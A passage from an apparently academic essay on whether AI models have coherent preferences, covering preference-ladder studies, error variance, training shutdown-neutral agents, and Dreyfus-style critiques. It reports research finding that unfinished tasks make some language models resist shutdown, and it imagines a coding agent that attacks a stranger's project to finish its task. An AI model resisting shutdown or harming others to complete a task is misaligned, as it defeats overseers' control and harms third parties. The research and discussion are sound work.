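
These ratios depend on setting the utility of "no change" at zero, so they are less meaningful than the changes in rank. Trhlik and colleagues also can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. A model writing someone else's Reddit post might reasonably choose what that person would choose. A defender of a single utility function could treat "one death averted, in a school essay" as a separate outcome. As with Shah's construction, the function would then fit every answer but couldn't predict the model's choices in a new context.

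### Ladders and chosen tasks

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, forming a ladder that might run, for example, from restoring one fishing spot to restoring a whole river. They asked models to choose between every step and each of the same 30 unrelated outcomes, repeating each question 20 times. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a higher step less often than a lower one against the same alternative.

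When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time on average. When they compared the steps with the unrelated outcomes, only 59.5 percent of the seven-step sequences never dipped. The table shows this percentage for some of the models, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
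| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did best in its family, so coherence on this test doesn't always increase with size. Reasoning helped all three GPT models but not GLM.

However, one changed answer out of 20 can make a whole sequence fail the test, even if the sequence generally rises. A completely flat sequence also passes, because it never dips. Opus 4.6 got the top score partly because its choices changed little from one step to the next.

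A dip can also come from incomplete preferences rather than circular ones. Suppose a model can't rank a new library against any version of the river cleanup. If it has to choose, it may pick the cleanup at step 4 and the library at step 5. Petersen's rule allows an agent with gaps in its preferences to make such choices, and the agent avoids a sure loss if it remembers what it gave up. Ajavi and colleagues count this pattern as incoherence, but a forced choice can't distinguish incoherent preferences from incomplete ones.

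These studies all asked models what they would choose without making them act on the answer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, by contrast, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start the task they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and in another they chose between two work tasks drawn from 44 occupations.

On the questions, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the weaker models often chose options by their position, which also produces cycles. When Wang and colleagues removed the six models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. The work tasks showed no clear trend after similar filtering.

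Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because choosing an option by its position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit the model, but less convincing if models choose by position when they have no preference, as the evidence in *Utility Engineering* suggests. So there is fair evidence that circular preferences become rarer as models become more capable, but much less evidence that models acquire one stable scale of value.

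The models chose the shorter version of a job more often when the job was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. This tendency was stronger in more capable models, although developers had no obvious reason to train for it. These preferences are about what a model does in its next answer, so unlike preferences about the distant future, they give it little reason to gather resources.

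### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A model could have orderly preferences and still act erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore studied mistakes instead of preferences. They gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence."

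A model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model improves. Suppose one model has an error of 0.20, with 0.05 from bias and 0.15 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 75 percent. A better model might have an error of 0.10, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance. Its error is half as large, but its error-incoherence is 90 percent.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more inconsistent the longer the models reasoned or acted, in science questions, software repairs and safety tests. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent mistakes than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their mistakes were about as inconsistent or more so.

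In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved faster at identifying the goal than at pursuing it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is a useful warning against assuming that every failure reveals a hidden aim. It doesn't contradict the trend in *Utility Engineering*, though, because a chess player can always prefer winning to losing and still lose in a different way each time.

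The forecast also depends on how well systems correct their mistakes. Averaging 32 answers cuts the variance by a factor of about 32, but an agent can't average actions that it can't undo. The study used models from 2025, and later agents can complete much longer tasks. If long tasks require coherence, as one defender of the coherence argument held, developers have found ways to make agents coherent enough for those tasks.

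### Training a preference gap

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), by Thornley and four co-authors, proposed a way to train agents with preferential gaps. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a later experiment by Cullen and colleagues that builds on Thornley's work. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins until it shuts down, and it can postpone the shutdown by stepping on a button. The aim is for the agent to prefer more coins to fewer between runs of the same length, but to have no preference between runs of different lengths.

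An ordinary reward for coins would teach the agent to press the button whenever doing so let it collect more coins. The experiment instead used a reward that shrinks when the agent repeats a run length. In a simplified version, the agent plays the same grid twice, can't remember the first run during the second, and collects every coin it can. A run earns 1 if its length is new and 0.9 if it repeats the earlier length.

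- An agent that always presses the button earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.
- An agent that presses it half the time earns 2 if the lengths differ and 1.9 if they match, for an average of 1.95.

Without memory, the agent can't take turns between the two lengths, so the best it can do is choose at random.

Cullen and colleagues scored the agents on Neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length, and Usefulness, which compares the coins collected with the most available in a run of that length. For example, if an agent chooses short and long runs equally often and collects 3 of 4 coins in the short ones and all 6 in the long ones, its Usefulness is ½ × 3/4 + ½ × 6/6 = 0.875. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

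Researchers can build simple agents that act as though they have preferential gaps. An agent passes the small-improvement test if it still chooses shorter and longer runs equally often after someone adds a coin to the longer run. But these agents don't show that ordinary training produces gaps, because researchers designed the reward to create them.

The result also depends on what counts as an outcome. Within a single run, the agent has no preference between run lengths. But if an outcome is a whole series of runs, the same agent maximizes expected reward and has complete preferences. The agent's designers care about the single run because that is when it might resist shutdown.

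Language models may be bad at choosing at random. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), they sample poorly even from simple distributions, and they heavily favor the letter C when they write multiple-choice questions. A model with a similar bias might usually choose long runs without preferring them. Models can convert random numbers from one standard distribution to another, so a designer could perhaps supply the randomness from outside.

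There is also some evidence that ordinary training can produce the behavior Thornley wants to avoid. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that unfinished tasks make some leading language models resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites their work and presents a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test.

### Judgment and conduct

A language model's stated values can differ from its behavior, as two studies cited by Wang and colleagues found. Shen, Clark and Mitra found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. Huang and colleagues found that different models gave nearly the same account of their values but often didn't act in line with it.

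Suppose a coding agent says, when asked separately, that attacking a stranger's project would be harmful, and then attacks one to finish a task. Anyone who had inferred the agent's utility function from its answer would probably have predicted that it would leave the project alone. The answer would have been a poor guide to the agent's conduct, but the mismatch wouldn't prove that no single utility function fits the agent. It might consider the attack harmful but value finishing the task more, and people make trade-offs like this too.

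Zhou and Ackerman tried to get better work from models by offering rewards the models preferred, and found no reliable effect. If the utilities fitted to a model's answers governed its behavior, we would expect a more attractive reward to make some difference.

Values that vary with context fit this evidence better than a single utility function does. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* describes a similar picture. This is a concern because a safety test in one context may reveal little about how a system behaves in another.

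### Programmers without bodies

Language-model agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have no human body, and nobody gave them a list of rules for deciding which of a project's files matter to a bug.

Trained AI systems count most clearly against Dreyfus's claim that intelligence requires a body. Brey found the claim most plausible as a claim about how intelligence develops, but these systems learned to write software without having bodies. Someone could reply that they learned from text written by people with bodies. That text probably wouldn't exist without such people, but a machine can still learn abstract work from it.

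These agents also count against Dreyfus's doubts about what computers could do. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, defends a view of machine learning based on Heidegger, but accepts that Dreyfus was partly wrong about the engineering. Dreyfus had doubted that computers could beat chess champions or handle ambiguity. Shakeri also accepts that deep learning does not need endless rules about context.

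The mechanism that does this in most language models is called attention. The model scores how relevant each word is to the word it is processing and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a word = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the words

Suppose the model is processing "hot," and the only other words are "salsa," which scores 2, and "plate," which scores 0. The weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so "salsa" has much more influence on the result. In a warning about a plate from the oven, "plate" might get the higher score. The formula stays the same, but the scores depend on the sentence and on what the model learned in training. The regress that worried Dreyfus ends because the model calculates how much weight to give each word.

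However, this success doesn't count against Dreyfus's criticism of the programs he studied, because engineers made progress on ordinary language largely by giving up on hand-written rules. Language models may also have something like the background that Dreyfus described, in a form other than a list of facts. Software is a relatively favorable test, because a program often produces an error message when something is wrong and engineers can check it with automatic tests, while someone planning Savage's picnic has no such tests.

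Some of the evidence fits the situated critique well. Trhlik and colleagues found that asking a model a question with no task attached produced formal, cautious reasoning, much like that of a school essay, so it didn't reveal the model's choices free of context. Suchman held that action depends essentially on its circumstances, and this seems true of language models too, although a model's behavior can depend on its circumstances without being a sensible response to them.

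Suchman's photocopier failed because it couldn't detect what its users were doing. A language model may have the relevant information and still not act on it, as when it states a value and then ignores it. Shakeri would attribute such a failure to AI systems' lack of care, Heidegger's term for the way things matter to a being with something at stake. On this view, a model can assign probabilities of 60 and 40 percent to two interpretations, but it can't recognize that a situation calls for commitment instead of calculation.

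This may be true, but it is hard to test. If Shakeri's claim is compatible with machines succeeding at any task, it can't predict which ones they will fail at.

### What agents do with plans

A coding agent may write a plan before it changes anything. STRIPS passed its plans to a separate program, but in a coding agent the same model usually writes the plan and carries it out. It can reread the plan alongside the latest error messages. This makes the plan more like advice to an intelligent reader, which is how Agre and Chapman preferred to think of plans, though a reader can also follow advice mechanically.

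An early experiment suggests that a model's written thoughts affect how well it acts, and don't just describe its actions afterward. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between writing down its thoughts and acting. The thoughts could set a goal, record progress or change the plan after a surprise. On simulated household tasks, the best ReAct version succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a version that acted without writing thoughts.

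Models can also follow written instructions as a program. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports that leading models can't reliably produce random numbers directly, but can carry out the steps of a simple pseudo-random generator, a fixed procedure whose results look random. This is nearly the opposite of Dreyfus's account of human skill, in which people easily do things they can't express as rules.

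The software repairs in *The Hot Mess of AI* offer less direct evidence. When a model tried the same repair many times, the number of actions varied, and the attempts that took more actions had less consistent results. So the model was not repeating one fixed plan for each problem. But it might have written a different plan each time and followed it rigidly, or written similar plans and revised them in different ways.

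An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities in the same way as the two Tower of Hanoi programs, by changing the situation after the agent has made its plan. For example, the experimenter could rename a file that the plan mentions. An agent that treats the plan as a resource should look for the file under its new name, while one that treats it as a program would keep trying to open the file under its old name. None of these studies included this test. They show that language models can use written instructions in both ways, but not which way coding agents usually use their own plans.
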